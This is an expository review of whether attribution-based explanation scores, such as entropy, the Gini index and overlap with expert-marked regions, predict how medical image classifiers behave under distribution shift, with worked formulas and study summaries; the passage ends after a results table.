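# Can scalar summaries of model explanations serve as predictors of safe behaviour?

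## Explanations, scores and behaviour under changed conditions

An explanation score is a single number that summarises how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers compute it from explanations of individual outputs, such as a map of the pixels that influenced a diagnosis, or from the network's internal structure. Developers can obtain it before deployment, when they only partly know the conditions the network will face. If low scores correlated with later failures, developers would have a warning that ordinary testing does not give.

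Ordinary testing may not show how a network will behave under changed conditions. Suppose a hospital trains two networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and both are right on 90% of new images from the same hospital. The first responds to the outline of the heart, while the second responds to a metal marker in the corner of the image, because the cardiac ward, where most patients with enlarged hearts stay, uses its own marker. The test result doesn't distinguish them, but at a hospital with different markers, the first network should still work and the second will not.

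The marker is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in general. The move to another hospital is a distribution shift, a change in the conditions that produce the inputs. Images from the training conditions are in-distribution, and images from different conditions are out-of-distribution (OOD).

The example is a slightly simplified version of a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems and tested them at a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network trained on both systems reached 0.931 on new images from them and 0.815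 in Indiana. Pneumonia was much more common in the images from Mount Sinai Hospital (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (1.2%), so ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the image, reached 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of their images. One of its strongest cues was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital system, so covering the token would not have removed the shortcut.

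Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from the training hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROCs were 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are rough. Still, the network that scored higher on images from the training hospitals did no better in Indiana, and probably did worse.

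A test set from the same source as the training data contains the same shortcuts, so any two rules that agree on the test set have the same test accuracy, even if they would disagree on other data. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) reproduces this situation with tiny coloured images that two unrelated rules classify equally well, one based on the four corner pixels and the other on three pixels in the top row. Models given standard training learned the corner rule every time.

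Networks can learn many such rules from medical data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists scanner makes, surgical skin markings and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. Relying on chest drains, the example in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), is more dangerous. Drains treat a collapsed lung, so they appear in many images with that label, but a network that relies on them will miss patients not yet treated.

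### Attribution methods

Explanations might distinguish such networks without any images from the new hospital. The most common kind of explanation gives each part of the input an attribution, a value for its influence on the output. Together, these values form an attribution map. In the formulas below, x is the input, xᵢ is one part of it (such as a pixel), and S(x) is the network's output for the class in question.

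The input gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each part:

Rᵢ = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

A pixel's gradient measures how much the model's output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Many studies use its absolute value. Maps of these gradients tend to be visually noisy, as Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Explainability*, and several later methods are designed to reduce the noise.

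Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the value of the part itself:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain the difference between using the gradient alone and multiplying it by the input. Their example forecasts capital from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar in the second investment raises the forecast more. But with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, multiplying each gradient by its input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so the first contributes more to the total. The two methods can rank the same inputs in opposite orders without either being wrong.

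Both fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both assign nothing to x, although x alone lifted the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, often a black image, to the actual input:

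Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. The attributions always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. However, they depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black receives zero attribution whatever its role.

Occlusion needs no gradients. It removes a part, usually by setting it to zero, and records the drop in the output:

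Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x with xᵢ removed)

Occlusion also gives 1 for the flat function. It is slow because the network must run once for each part. Ancona and colleagues show that the patch size changes the map. The output may also drop because an image with a hole in it is odd.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image models, offer something that looks like a ready-made attribution. Each layer computes a new representation for every position (a word or an image patch) as a weighted mix of the representations at other positions, and the attention weights are the weights in that mix. They mislead in the higher layers, where each position already carries information from many others. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. For each layer, they average the attention of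 its parallel units, called heads, into a matrix A and mix it with the identity matrix I, which represents the direct path that carries each position's content past the attention step:

Â = 0.5·A + 0.5·I

They then multiply these matrices from the last layer, L, down to the first:

Rollout = Â(L) · Â(L−1) · … · Â(1)

In a small network that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural, last-layer rollout ranked the words in much the same order as deleting them one by one did. The rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 means the same order, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. In a sentiment classifier, neither method agreed much with input gradients (0.13 and 0.09), so rollout's advantage over raw attention does not hold everywhere. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout also yields the same map for every class. Rollout therefore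 cannot separate the evidence for one diagnosis from the evidence for another.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An attribution map can look right to a doctor and still misrepresent the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. Researchers usually measure plausibility against marked evidence, the image regions or words that people have marked as relevant to the answer. For the network that responds to the marker, a map centred on the marker is faithful but implausible, while a map centred on the heart would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation.

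A low plausibility score can therefore mean either that the network relies on the wrong thing or that the attribution method misreports what it relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could tell these errors apart. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, avoided this problem by controlling what the networks could learn. They trained some networks on pictures with a translucent watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, and others on pictures where the watermark was equally common in both classes or absent. The first group's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark no longer went with the class, which showed that these networks relied on it. Yet five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all the networks, including those that had never seen it in training. For conspicuous features like this, attribution maps mainly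 show what stands out in the picture. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much attribution fell on it, while its link to the class during training explained at most 3%.

Attention can be misread in the same way. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a head that, in 62% of 200 chest X-rays, favoured the corner where hospitals stamp text. Switching off that head in an X-ray classifier changed 5% of predictions, at about the same rate whether or not the head had favoured the corner. They conclude that other components carry the same information and that tests of the output cannot detect the shortcut. The results fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that the head responds to sharp contrast and the classifier makes little use of the head. They first found the head in a network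 trained on everyday photographs, not X-rays, so that network's attention to the corner cannot reflect a learned link between hospital codes and disease.

### From a map to one number per network

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) compute a network's explanation score from one attribution map per test image. For each map, they keep as many of the highest-attribution pixels as the marked region contains, then divide the overlap between these pixels and the marked region by their union. If the marked region has 1,000 pixels and 500 of the top 1,000 fall inside it, the result is 500/1,500, or about 0.33. They average these results over the test images to get the network's score.

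The average hides differences between images. A network that scores 0.5 on every image gets the same average as one that scores 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest, though the second may be responding to a marker whenever one is present. Other scores do not use the maps. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) ranks networks by their expected out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy using only their weights. It compares circuits, the parts of a network's units and connections that carry out a given behaviour.

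A score for a network is also different from a monitor, which flags single inputs while the network is in use. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested a monitor built on this ratio:

E = (share of attribution inside the chest) ÷ (share of the image that the chest covers)

A value of 1 means that attribution is no denser in the chest than elsewhere. Over 303,768 decisions by each of two networks at three sites, adding E to the network's own confidence never improved the AUROC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. For one network, the relation between E and correctness reversed between hospitals. This is strong evidence against this kind of monitor. It does not settle whether the average of E would rank thirty different networks by reliability, because the factors that make an image hard may differ from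 those that make a network reliable.

### Predicting, choosing and training

Prediction is the least demanding use of a score, because the score need only correlate with the later behaviour of networks that nobody trained or selected using it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small transformers on synthetic tasks where networks could reach perfect in-distribution accuracy but follow different rules on out-of-distribution data. Attention patterns on in-distribution data predicted which rule each network followed. Some of these patterns suppressed the rule they predicted, so a measure can usefully predict behaviour without correctly describing its causes. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability to anticipate failures before any test reveals them,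 but accept that its claims must first prove falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

A score is harder to rely on when choosing among networks. A developer who trains fifty candidates and deploys the one with the best score needs the score to predict safe behaviour even among the top-scoring candidates. Selection also favours networks that score well by luck or for some irrelevant reason. This is one way to get the effect described by Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target.

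Training on the score is the most severe test, because the optimiser then changes the network to improve the score. Ross and colleagues introduced the right-reasons penalty, a term in the training loss that penalises attribution outside the marked evidence. This penalty could fail because a network can depend on a feature whose gradient is zero, as the flat function above shows. A small gradient at the marker therefore does not prove that the network ignores the marker.

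### Rank correlation and the outcome to be predicted

Studies of prediction usually report a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how far two measures put networks in the same order. The usual version, Spearman's, replaces each value by its rank. For n networks without ties, with dᵢ as the difference between the two ranks of network i, it is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose that five networks rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by explanation score and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by OOD accuracy. The squared differences add up to 4, so the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Of the 120 possible orders of five networks, 8 agree at least this well, so chance would produce such a result about once in fifteen tries. Ranks also leave out the accuracies themselves, so a correlation of 1 can occur when the five networks differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, or when all five are unfit for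 use.

Most studies measure accuracy under a distribution shift, which is only one part of safety. A serious failure can occur even when an overall figure is good. When Chapagai and colleagues moved one of their networks to Stanford Hospital, it still ranked patients for fluid in the lungs with an AUROC above 0.82, but with the old decision threshold it detected only 0.8% of cases, down from 42.4%.

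Good accuracy at a new hospital does not rule out shortcuts. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that their networks lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals, and that swapping the left-right markers between images shifted the predictions. Other irrelevant cues, such as the patient's position, carried over between image collections, so some of the remaining performance may also have relied on shortcuts. For language models, safe behaviour also includes not lying and not complying with harmful requests, which an accuracy test may not measure.

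## How concentrated the attributions are

The simplest explanation scores measure whether a network's attributions fall on a few parts of the input or on many. Developers can compute them from the attribution maps alone, without data from the new conditions and without doctors to mark the relevant regions. People who use these scores usually prefer concentrated maps. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) gives the common reason, that a person can understand such maps more easily. For concentration to predict safe behaviour, networks with concentrated attributions would also have to fail less often when conditions change.

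### Entropy, the Gini index and the top-k share

Each score starts by turning the attributions into shares. With N parts, the share of part i is

pᵢ = |Rᵢ| / Σⱼ |Rⱼ|

The shares add up to 1. Because of the absolute values, evidence against a diagnosis counts in the same way as evidence for it.

Normalised entropy measures spread:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln N

The normalised entropy is 0 when one part has all the attribution and 1 when all parts have equal shares. Without the division by ln N, the maximum would grow with the size of the input, from 1.39 for four parts to 10.8 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

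The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, measures concentration. It sorts the shares from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍N₎, and gives the small ones more weight:

G = 1 − 2·Σₖ p₍ₖ₎·(N − k + 0.5)/N

The index is 0 when all parts have equal shares of the attribution. When one of N parts has all of it, the index is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.75 for four parts and almost 1 for a large image.

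The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares:

Tₖ = p₍N₎ + p₍N−1₎ + … + p₍N−k+1₎

Suppose an X-ray has only four parts: the heart, the lungs, the ribs and the hospital's marker. If the heart has a 0.85 share of the attribution and the other parts have 0.05 each, the sum in the Gini formula is 0.05 × (0.875 + 0.625 + 0.375) + 0.85 × 0.125 = 0.2. The index is then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The table compares this map with four others.

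| Heart | Lungs | Ribs | Marker | Normalised entropy | Gini index | Top-1 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The scores can disagree even on an input this small. The map with 0.70 on the heart is more concentrated by top-1 share than the map split between heart and lungs, but less concentrated by entropy and the Gini index.

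### Why concentration does not identify a shortcut

A network that relies on the heart and one that relies on the marker get identical scores in the table. Moving the shares among the parts of any map leaves all three scores unchanged, because entropy is a sum, so the order of its terms makes no difference, and the other two formulas sort the shares first. So for every map concentrated on real evidence, there is a possible map concentrated on a shortcut with the same score, and no threshold can separate the two.

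A spread score can't guarantee safe behaviour, by this argument, but it could still correlate with it, because training might produce some of these maps far more often than others. If networks that learn shortcuts usually had scattered attributions, the score would predict failures even though it doesn't measure where the attributions fall.

The correlation could also run the other way, because many shortcuts are small. Suppose that the attribution falls evenly on m of the N pixels and nowhere else. The formulas then reduce to

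G = 1 − m/N and H = ln m / ln N

In a picture of 10,000 pixels, a heart might cover 1,500 and a marker 50. Attributions spread evenly over the heart would have a Gini index of 0.85 and a normalised entropy of 0.79. Spread evenly over the marker, they would have values of 0.995 and 0.42. A developer who preferred concentrated attributions would therefore deploy a network that relies on the marker over one that relies on the heart.

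This is arithmetic, not an experimental result, and some shortcuts are large. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital system, so a network could pick up that shortcut from the whole image. Signs of disease also vary in size, since a lung nodule covers a few pixels while pneumonia can fill both lungs. Whether concentration is a good or bad sign may therefore depend on the disease and the shortcut.

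### Adversarial training and sparse attributions

The main reason to think these scores might predict safe behaviour comes from research on adversarial attacks. An adversarial attack changes an image too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make the network give a different answer. The standard defence is adversarial training, which replaces each training image with the most harmful version an attacker could make within a set limit. This limit, ε, usually applies to the change in each pixel.

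Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, explain why this defence should make attributions sparser, meaning concentrated on fewer parts. Their theory covers networks with a single layer, where each input xᵢ has one weight wᵢ and the label y is +1 or −1. The attacker does the most damage by shifting every input by ε, against the sign of its weight when y is +1 and with the sign when y is −1. If the ordinary loss is g(−y·Σwᵢxᵢ), with g an increasing function, the loss under attack is

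g(ε·Σ|wᵢ| − y·Σwᵢxᵢ)

Large weights now increase the loss in proportion to ε. Whether training keeps a weight depends on the strength of its feature, which is the average of y·xᵢ over the training data after centring the feature between the two classes. Chalasani and colleagues prove that, for a convex loss and a feature independent of the others within each class, training steps shrink the weight on average if the feature's strength is below ε. With ε = 0.1, training pushes the weight of a feature with strength 0.05 towards zero, while a feature with strength 0.5 can keep a large weight.

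In a one-layer network, integrated gradients give each input an attribution proportional to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where wᵢ is the input's weight and x′ is the baseline, so an input with zero weight gets no attribution. Chalasani and colleagues also show that, for one-layer networks with a convex loss, adversarial training is mathematically the same as training that penalises the largest total attribution that any input change within the limit can produce. Here, the attributions explain how the loss changes when the input changes.

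They had no such theory for deep networks, so they ran experiments. The table shows how much the Gini index of integrated gradients rose compared with ordinary training, and how much accuracy fell on unaltered test data. For comparison, it includes an ℓ₁ penalty, a common method that directly encourages small weights. They used deep networks for the three image datasets and one-layer models for the two tabular datasets, Mushroom and Spambase.

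| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy drop | Gini gain, ℓ₁ penalty | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (emails) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

Attributions became sparser on all five datasets. In the deep networks, the ℓ₁ penalty had much less effect, so smaller weights probably don't fully explain the sparser attributions there. This is evidence that robustness to tiny changes by an attacker goes with concentrated attributions. However, the accuracies were measured on ordinary test data, and neither they nor this kind of robustness show how a model would perform at a new hospital.

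The theory itself gives a reason for doubt. A feature's strength is its association with the label in the training data, and a shortcut can be as strong as the real evidence or stronger. Adversarial training would then remove many weak features but keep the shortcut, which would receive a larger share of the attribution than before.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied this problem in a linear model with separate genuine and spurious features. Adversarial training made the model rely more on the spurious features when the total size of the attack was limited (the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ norms). When the limit applied to each input separately, as in the experiments of Chalasani and colleagues, this happened only if the spurious features had a larger scale than the genuine ones. A bright metal marker on a grey X-ray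 might meet that condition. Moayeri and colleagues did not measure whether the affected models had sparser attributions, so the idea that reliance on a shortcut can produce sparse attributions remains unconfirmed.

Cleaner maps may also reflect the attribution method more than the network. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 image networks using nine attribution methods and 2,000 images that the networks classified correctly. It checked whether the attributions fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the main object, not how spread out they were. Adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones with the three gradient-based methods, but there was no significant difference with methods that use the network's last convolutional layer or mask parts of the image. If the networks had learned to rely more on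 the object, the other methods should have shown improvement too. A likely explanation is that a gradient measures how much a small change to a pixel affects the output, and adversarial training limits that effect.

Good localisation was not associated with high accuracy across the 12 networks either. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76% of test images correctly, compared with 56% for the adversarially trained version, which localised better. Under attack, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0.35% and the adversarially trained version's to 36%. Nourelahi and colleagues call accuracy under attack "out-of-distribution accuracy", but an attacker altered these images; they do not come from new conditions such as another hospital.

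*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) examined the faithfulness of attribution maps in ordinary and robust networks, using photographs and three sets of medical images. It added a scaled-down attribution map to each image and measured how far accuracy fell, assuming that a faithful map identifies the pixels whose change lowers accuracy most. Bayesian networks, one type of robust network, consistently did well with plain gradients. In general, though, robust networks' maps looked more convincing but were no more faithful.

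### Resolution, method and baseline

The difference between robust and ordinary networks can also disappear, depending on how finely the map divides the image. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, with four adversarially trained variants. The task was to identify from a brain scan which picture a person had been looking at. A simple model translated each scan into the network's internal representation of a picture, and the researchers covered patches of the picture to find which regions mattered for the match. They did this for 982 pictures and four participants.

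At full resolution, the average normalised entropy was 0.99 for all five networks. The average Gini index was 0.23 for ordinary CLIP and between 0.23 and 0.28 for the robust variants. The Gini index varied much less between networks than between pictures. For one participant, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.42 across pictures in ordinary CLIP. Bok and colleagues also compared the 1% of pixels with the highest attribution in ordinary CLIP and in a robust variant, and found that the overlap between the two sets was on average less than a tenth of their union. Networks with nearly the same spread of attribution were therefore relying on different regions, which is consistent with the permutation argument.

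The networks separated when Bok and colleagues merged neighbouring pixels to make the maps coarser, with entropy falling for the robust variants but staying about the same for ordinary CLIP. This can happen because coarser maps reveal whether the attribution is clumped together. For example, if 100 pixels in a map of 10,000 share all the attribution equally, the Gini index is 0.99. Merging the map into 10-by-10 blocks leaves the index at 0.99 if those pixels fill one block, but lowers it to 0 if each block contains one of them. However, moving the whole clump from the heart to the marker still leaves the score unchanged.

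Bok and colleagues did not test the spread of attributions as a predictor, but their tables allow a rough comparison. Averaged over the four participants, the Gini index ranks the five networks in the same order as their accuracy at finding the right picture. On a second dataset, whose test pictures came from categories absent from the training data, the rank correlation with accuracy is only 0.2. Five networks, four of them variants of the fifth, are far too few to establish either relationship, but the drop shows why agreement on one dataset is weak evidence for agreement on another.

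Changing the attribution method can change the Gini index more than changing the network does. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, computed the index for six methods on each of six image networks. On ResNet101, it ranged from 0.60 with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, to 0.83 with IDGI, a version of integrated gradients that weights pixels by their squared gradients. With ordinary integrated gradients, all six networks fell between 0.65 and 0.75.

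The order of the networks also depends on the attribution method, so a developer who uses the same method for every candidate could get a different ranking by choosing another. ViT-Base, a transformer, had the most concentrated attributions of the six networks under IDGI, with a Gini index of 0.93. Under a method that starts from a blurred image instead of a black one, it had the least concentrated, at 0.70, though by a very small margin. The rank correlation between the two orders, calculated from the networks' Gini indices, is −0.14.

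Entropy and the Gini index also gave conflicting results. On ResNet101, guided integrated gradients had the highest entropy of the six methods, which makes its maps the most spread out, but also the second-highest Gini index, which makes them among the most concentrated. This may be partly because Myana and colleagues computed entropy on a greyscale picture of the map and the Gini index on a different rendering. A spread score reported without such details is hard to compare with scores from other studies.

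Myana and colleagues conclude that concentration measures contain no information about where the attribution lies. This follows from the formulas and does not depend on the example of IDGI, which had the highest Gini index on five of the six networks but the lowest overlap with the objects' outlines on all six. On ResNet101, its overlap was 0.02, compared with 0.08 for ordinary integrated gradients. The overlap measure exaggerates this difference because it counts only pixels above a fixed fraction of the map's maximum. A few extreme pixels push the others below the threshold, so even a map whose attribution lies entirely on the object can score badly. IDGI was also among the best methods when Myana and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pixels and measured the loss of confidence. Its low overlap is therefore weak evidence that it picks out the wrong pixels.

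Myana and colleagues also object that a spread score can't distinguish noise from evidence that is itself spread out. Random flecks across an image raise the entropy, as does a disease that affects both lungs. A method could then lower the entropy either by removing noise or by dropping half of the diseased tissue from the map. They therefore treat concentration as a possible side effect of a cleaner map, not as a measure of how clean the map is.

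*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) points out that integrated gradients also depend on the baseline, the path from the baseline to the image, and the number of steps along that path. Suppose a network adds up the brightness of the four parts of the X-ray, and the metal marker has a brightness of 0.9 and the other parts 0.1 each. With a black baseline, the attributions are the brightnesses themselves, so the marker gets 75% of the total and the Gini index is 0.50. If only the baseline changes, from black to white, the attributions become the differences from 1, so the marker gets under 4% and the index falls to 0.21.

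The choice of baseline affects some real networks more than others. When Myana and colleagues replaced the black baseline in their own method with random noise, the overlap between the maps and the objects fell from 0.13 to 0.03 on EVA-02 but stayed at 0.16 on ResNet101. They did not report how the Gini index or entropy changed. But if the baseline affects networks so differently, using the same one for every candidate doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

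### Spread as a predictor of failure

No known study has computed entropy, the Gini index or a top-k share for a population of networks and compared the results with the networks' accuracy on out-of-distribution data. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless already uses the Gini index as a training penalty. The Jacobian norm, a related quantity that measures the overall size of a network's input gradients rather than their spread, had almost no predictive value in a comparison of 48 models.

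Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana (2025) come closest to testing spread itself. In *TriGuard*, they propose the entropy of integrated gradients as a measure of safety. They trained five types of network on each of three image datasets and compared entropy with the error rate under adversarial attack. Across the 15 networks, the correlation was −0.45, so networks with more spread-out attributions tended to make fewer errors under attack. This is the opposite of what we would expect if concentrated attributions were a sign of safety.

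This figure reflects differences between datasets as well as between networks. Mahato and colleagues did not divide the entropy by its maximum, which is higher for CIFAR-10 because its colour photographs contain about four times as many input values as the grey pictures in the other two datasets. All five CIFAR-10 networks had an entropy above 7.2, while no other network exceeded 6.2. They also had very low error rates under attack, which pulls the overall correlation down. Within each dataset, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about −0.3 for the digits, −0.5 for the clothing and +0.5 for the photographs. With five networks in each group, chance could easily produce any of these values.

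The error rates under attack are also doubtful. On CIFAR-10 they were at most 0.4%, although the same networks misclassified between 24% and 44% of the unaltered photographs. The rates probably include only predictions that the attack changed, in which case the attack was too weak to reveal much about the networks. Mahato and colleagues also trained all 15 networks with a penalty based on the entropy of their gradients, so the comparison does not show how the score behaves in networks trained without this penalty.

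Even if concentration clearly correlated with resistance to attack, it might not predict how a model behaves at a new hospital. Moayeri and colleagues found that relying on a spurious feature can make a model more resistant to attack, as long as the feature still correlates with the right answer in the test data. A network that relies on one hospital's marker could therefore pass an adversarial test on that hospital's images and still fail at another.

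## Agreement with the evidence that people mark as relevant

Marked evidence makes it possible to score where the attribution falls, which measures of spread leave out. A doctor outlines the part of the X-ray that should decide the diagnosis, and the score measures how well the attribution map agrees with the outline. This takes expert time, but developers can do it before they have any images from the new hospital.

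### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the share of attribution inside the marked region M:

P = Σ pᵢ, summed over the parts i in M

Suppose a doctor marks the heart in the four-part X-ray from the section on concentration. The map with 0.85 on the heart gets P = 0.85, and the map with 0.85 on the marker gets P = 0.05, although both have a Gini index of 0.60. The map split evenly between heart and lungs gets 0.50 but would get 1 if the doctor had also marked the lungs, so the score depends on the doctor's judgement as well as the network.

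Viviano and colleagues measure agreement with intersection over union (IoU). They take as many of the map's top pixels as there are pixels in the marked region, then divide the overlap between the two sets by their union. If a fraction q of the top pixels falls inside the region, the IoU is q/(2 − q). For a random map, q is about the region's share of the image, so the IoU is about 0.05 for a region that covers a tenth of the image and 0.33 for one that covers half. IoUs for regions of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

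IoU also ignores how large the attributions are, so a small shortcut can hardly lower it, however much the network relies on that shortcut. For example, in an image where the heart covers 1,500 pixels and a marker covers 50, the marker could have 90% of the attribution. If the 1,450 pixels with the next-highest attributions all lie in the heart, the IoU is 1,450/1,550, or 0.94, while P is at most 0.10.

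A cruder measure checks only whether the highest attribution falls inside the marked region. Chapagai and colleagues applied it to Grad-CAM, which maps the areas of a network's late-layer image features that raised its output. On 520 findings from Stanford, the highest attribution fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for their convolutional network and 38.1% for their vision transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most typical point, hit the outline 88.8% of the time. Yet the two networks ranked Stanford's patients almost equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.824 and 0.803. Grad-CAM suits transformers poorly, so part of the gap in agreement probably comes from the method. The convolutional network's rate also varied by disease, from 96% for enlarged hearts at the training hospital to 5% for thickened lung linings in Hanoi, so a network's average depends heavily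 on which diseases the test images contain.

For text, people mark words. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) gives "great movie" as typical marked evidence for a positive film review. Researchers can also use the AUROC here, as the chance that a random marked word has a higher attribution than a random unmarked one. Suppose that in "What a great movie this was" the attributions are 0.50 for "great", 0.20 for "this", 0.15 for "movie", 0.10 for "was" and less for the other two words. The marked word has the higher attribution in seven of the eight pairs of a marked and an unmarked word, all except "movie" and "this", so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

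Agreement measured on one dataset can overestimate agreement on another. *REFER* (2023) trained a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another and to select the words that people had marked. It measured agreement by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the top-ranked words are mostly marked ones. The area was 0.87 on new examples from the training dataset and 0.45 on a different dataset.

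### Shortcuts that reverse in the test data

Viviano and colleagues tested the assumption that networks which generalise well attribute their answers to the right anatomy. They used three tasks in which a shortcut goes with one answer in the training data and the opposite answer in the test data.

In the first task, the network had to tell whether a synthetic picture contained one cross or two. In the 500 training pictures, a small box sat in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right when there were two. The test pictures swapped these corners, so a network that relied entirely on the box would have an AUROC of 0 on them.

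The second task was to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest, which is Spanish, and one from the NIH. In training, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from PadChest, and in testing 90% came from the NIH. The marked region was a large circle that left out the edges of the image, where the two collections visibly differed. A high IoU on this task therefore shows that the attribution stays away from the edges, but not that it falls on the heart.

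The third task was to recognise pneumonia. X-rays can pass through the patient from front to back or from back to front, and 90% of the pneumonia cases in the training data came from one of these views, but only 10% of those in the test data did. The marked regions were boxes around the pneumonia.

Viviano and colleagues trained the same 18-layer network in six ways. Standard training did not use the marks. Masked training shuffled the pixels outside the marked region, which removed any usable shortcut there. ActDiff gave the network the original and shuffled versions of each image and penalised differences between its internal representations of them. In adversarial training, a second network was trained to detect from these representations whether the image was masked, and the first was trained to prevent this. GradMask and RRR are right-reasons penalties, which discourage gradients outside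 the marked region. They trained ten networks with each method, from different random starting points, and tested all of them on whole images.

On the synthetic pictures, networks with standard training learned to rely on the box and had an AUROC of 0. The masked, ActDiff and adversarial networks learned to count crosses. Training with either of the two penalties was unstable and never reached the best performance, but it kept the networks from relying on the box. Across all the networks, IoU and AUROC rose together. Masked training was a partial exception, because its networks generalised well but their explanations still attributed some of the output to the box.

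The X-ray tasks gave different results. The table shows averages over ten networks, with the IoU computed from integrated gradients.

| Training method | AUROC, site task | IoU, site task | AUROC, view task | IoU, view task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
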